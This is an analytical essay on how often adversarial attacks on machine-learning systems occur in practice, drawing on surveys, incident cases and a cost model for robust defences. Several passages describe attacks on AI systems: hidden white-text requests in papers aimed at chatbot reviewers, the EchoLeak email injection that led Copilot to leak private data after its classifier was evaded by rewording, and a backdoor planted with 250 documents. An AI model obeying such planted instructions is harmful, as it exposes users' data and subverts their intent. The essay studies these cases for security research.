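In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched for gradient attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

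This sample could easily have missed gradient attacks, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. Gradient attacks can make a network very confident in its wrong answers, so a phishing page made this way could have passed as harmless and never been sent to the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, even though nobody can prove it yet.

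They also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale activity, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer. The detector does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not find out which action led to a block. Such a system is a much harder target than a single model that returns its scores. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks with published success rates above 95 per cent did worse against commercial cloud services.

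Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

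The claim that attackers don't use gradients has since been repeated more widely than the evidence supports. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. Its own reasons, that outsiders can't normally see such a detector's weights or query it, are plausible. But an attacker can also search for a working attack without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes one who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best.

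### What practitioners report

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3 per cent, said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described an attack on the machine learning itself. Nine gave too little detail to tell, six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

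Three of the five cases were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the misreadings on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed or sabotaged the work. These workers fit Huang and Lederer's description of an opponent quite well, although they needed no knowledge of the model.

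*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a later survey of 271 practitioners, asked how much access outsiders had to their systems. Only 4.1 per cent reported enough access for a white-box evasion attack, but 34.6 per cent reported enough for attacks that don't require the model's weights. Most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 per cent of respondents set a limit in that range, while about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100 queries and a similar share set no limit.

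Among respondents, 6.6 per cent said their training data was publicly accessible. This figure understates the exposure to poisoning, because many others collected data from public sources, and 48.1 per cent fine-tuned models that came from someone else.

Neither survey can give a reliable rate of attack, because the researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts and online groups, and because people can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Awareness may also depend on training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a security background were more concerned about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Its survey had only 12 respondents, so this is weak evidence.

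### Documented attacks

In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to write racist messages. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, mentions Tay and examines eight other cases in detail. Several of the eight were academic demonstrations.

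Two of the others, both from 2019, involved security products. Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance, found text that it associated with harmless software, and added it to malware, which Cylance then classified as safe. Other researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left information about its decisions in the messages it processed. They used this information to train a copy of the model and to find messages that would get past the original. This is close to the textbook grey-box attack, but other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked.

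The most costly of the eight, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have changed the procedure, for example by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

Language models have made it possible to attack a system simply by writing instructions. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 research papers contained hidden requests for favourable reviews, written in white or tiny letters. The requests were meant for chatbots that reviewers might use. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work.

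In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such messages, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if meant for the human recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack, also from 2025, hid its instructions in pictures.

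| Case | Who attacked | What they knew about the system | Did they make a small change to a given input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Ordinary users | That it learned from conversations | No, they wrote new messages |
| Cylance, 2019 | Researchers | A great deal, from taking the product apart | No, they could add as much text as they liked |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Researchers | Information about its decisions | No, they could rewrite the message |
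| Tax office, reported 2021 | Criminals | Apparently only how the check worked | No, they made fake videos |
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Criminals | No sign of inside knowledge | No, they designed the whole page |
| Hidden review requests, 2025 | Authors of papers | A guess that reviewers used chatbots | Partly, since readers saw no difference |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | How Copilot found and filtered text | No, they wrote the email |

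The attackers all acted deliberately, and most aimed at a weakness in a particular kind of system, as Huang and Lederer's definition requires. Cylance's attackers came closest to having the full knowledge the definition of the opponent often assumes, because customers had the product on their own computers. None of the attackers had to keep their changes within a limit like 8/255. The hidden review requests met the condition that people shouldn't notice the change, but a norm would be a poor measure of a sentence in white letters.

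In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from neglect of established security and privacy practices. Better machine learning would not have prevented those incidents.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors from an ordinary model and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if

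z < A · p.

With 95 per cent accuracy and one attack in 100 inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the extra cost of training it.

Current defences on CIFAR-10 stop only about three-quarters of attacks with the usual budget, so the formula is too generous to them. It also matters that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If the defence stops a share R of attacks, and a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model breaks even when

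p = z/(kR + z).

With R = 0.75, Bunzel's average loss of 7.6 percentage points, and attacks as harmful as ordinary errors, about 9 per cent of all inputs would have to be attacks. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, 0.1 per cent is enough. A bank might well meet the second condition, but an app that sorts holiday photographs probably meets neither.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. They make exceptions for governments, banks, companies whose models go into other companies' products, and products that attackers can take apart at home. For everyone else, they recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query the model and checking a random sample of its decisions.

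Their general argument is sound, but it relies on their own estimates of how often attacks happen. They put the probability of poisoning near zero, partly because an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would do something easier instead. That reasoning looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

### Is the simple game still useful?

Worst-case tests reveal unreliable models even if nobody attacks them. Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this reply to their criticism, and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Raff and colleagues likewise defend attack research as a way to find out what models learn. This is a good reason to run the tests but a weaker reason to use the defences, since adversarial training can make a network worse at handling fog and low contrast.

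Another reply is that attacks will get cheaper. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies fix their ordinary security problems, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. AI agents make this more plausible, since they can already attack published defences for a few dollars each. But those agents had the defences' code, which most attackers lack, and AI also makes ordinary fraud cheaper. The argument is strongest for products that people can download and study, because attackers can practise on them unnoticed.

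Researchers also defend the simple game as a first test for defences. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. A defence that fails against small changes must also fail against an opponent who can make those changes and others, provided that this opponent knows as much as the assumed one. Real attackers often know less. A spammer who can't see a model's weights, for example, may never find the change that would fool it.

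Success in the simple game is even weaker evidence of success in harder ones. Mądry and colleagues' defended network for handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within its budget. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around each digit, and the network's accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

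### Is ordinary bad data more common?

Lederer is almost certainly right that ordinary flaws in data are more common than attacks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. These test sets are carefully studied, so many companies' own data may be worse.

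There is no comparable figure for attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. This supports Lederer's claim only indirectly, because those accidents included user error and discrimination as well as problems with data. The count also ends before chatbots came into wide use, and it may miss many attacks, since a spammer who gets past a filter has no reason to publicize it.

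Even with a reliable count of incidents, a company wouldn't know which problem to deal with first, because the $77 million fraud would count as a single incident. In the break-even formula, an attack that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error matters as much as 100 such errors. Attackers also tend to choose the errors that benefit them, and can repeat one that works until somebody stops them.

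The frequency of attacks also depends on how an organization uses its model. Mud will cover about as many road signs whether or not a classifier can read them. But if a tax office starts paying out money based on a face-recognition check, its past record of attacks is a poor guide to how many criminals will try to fool the check.
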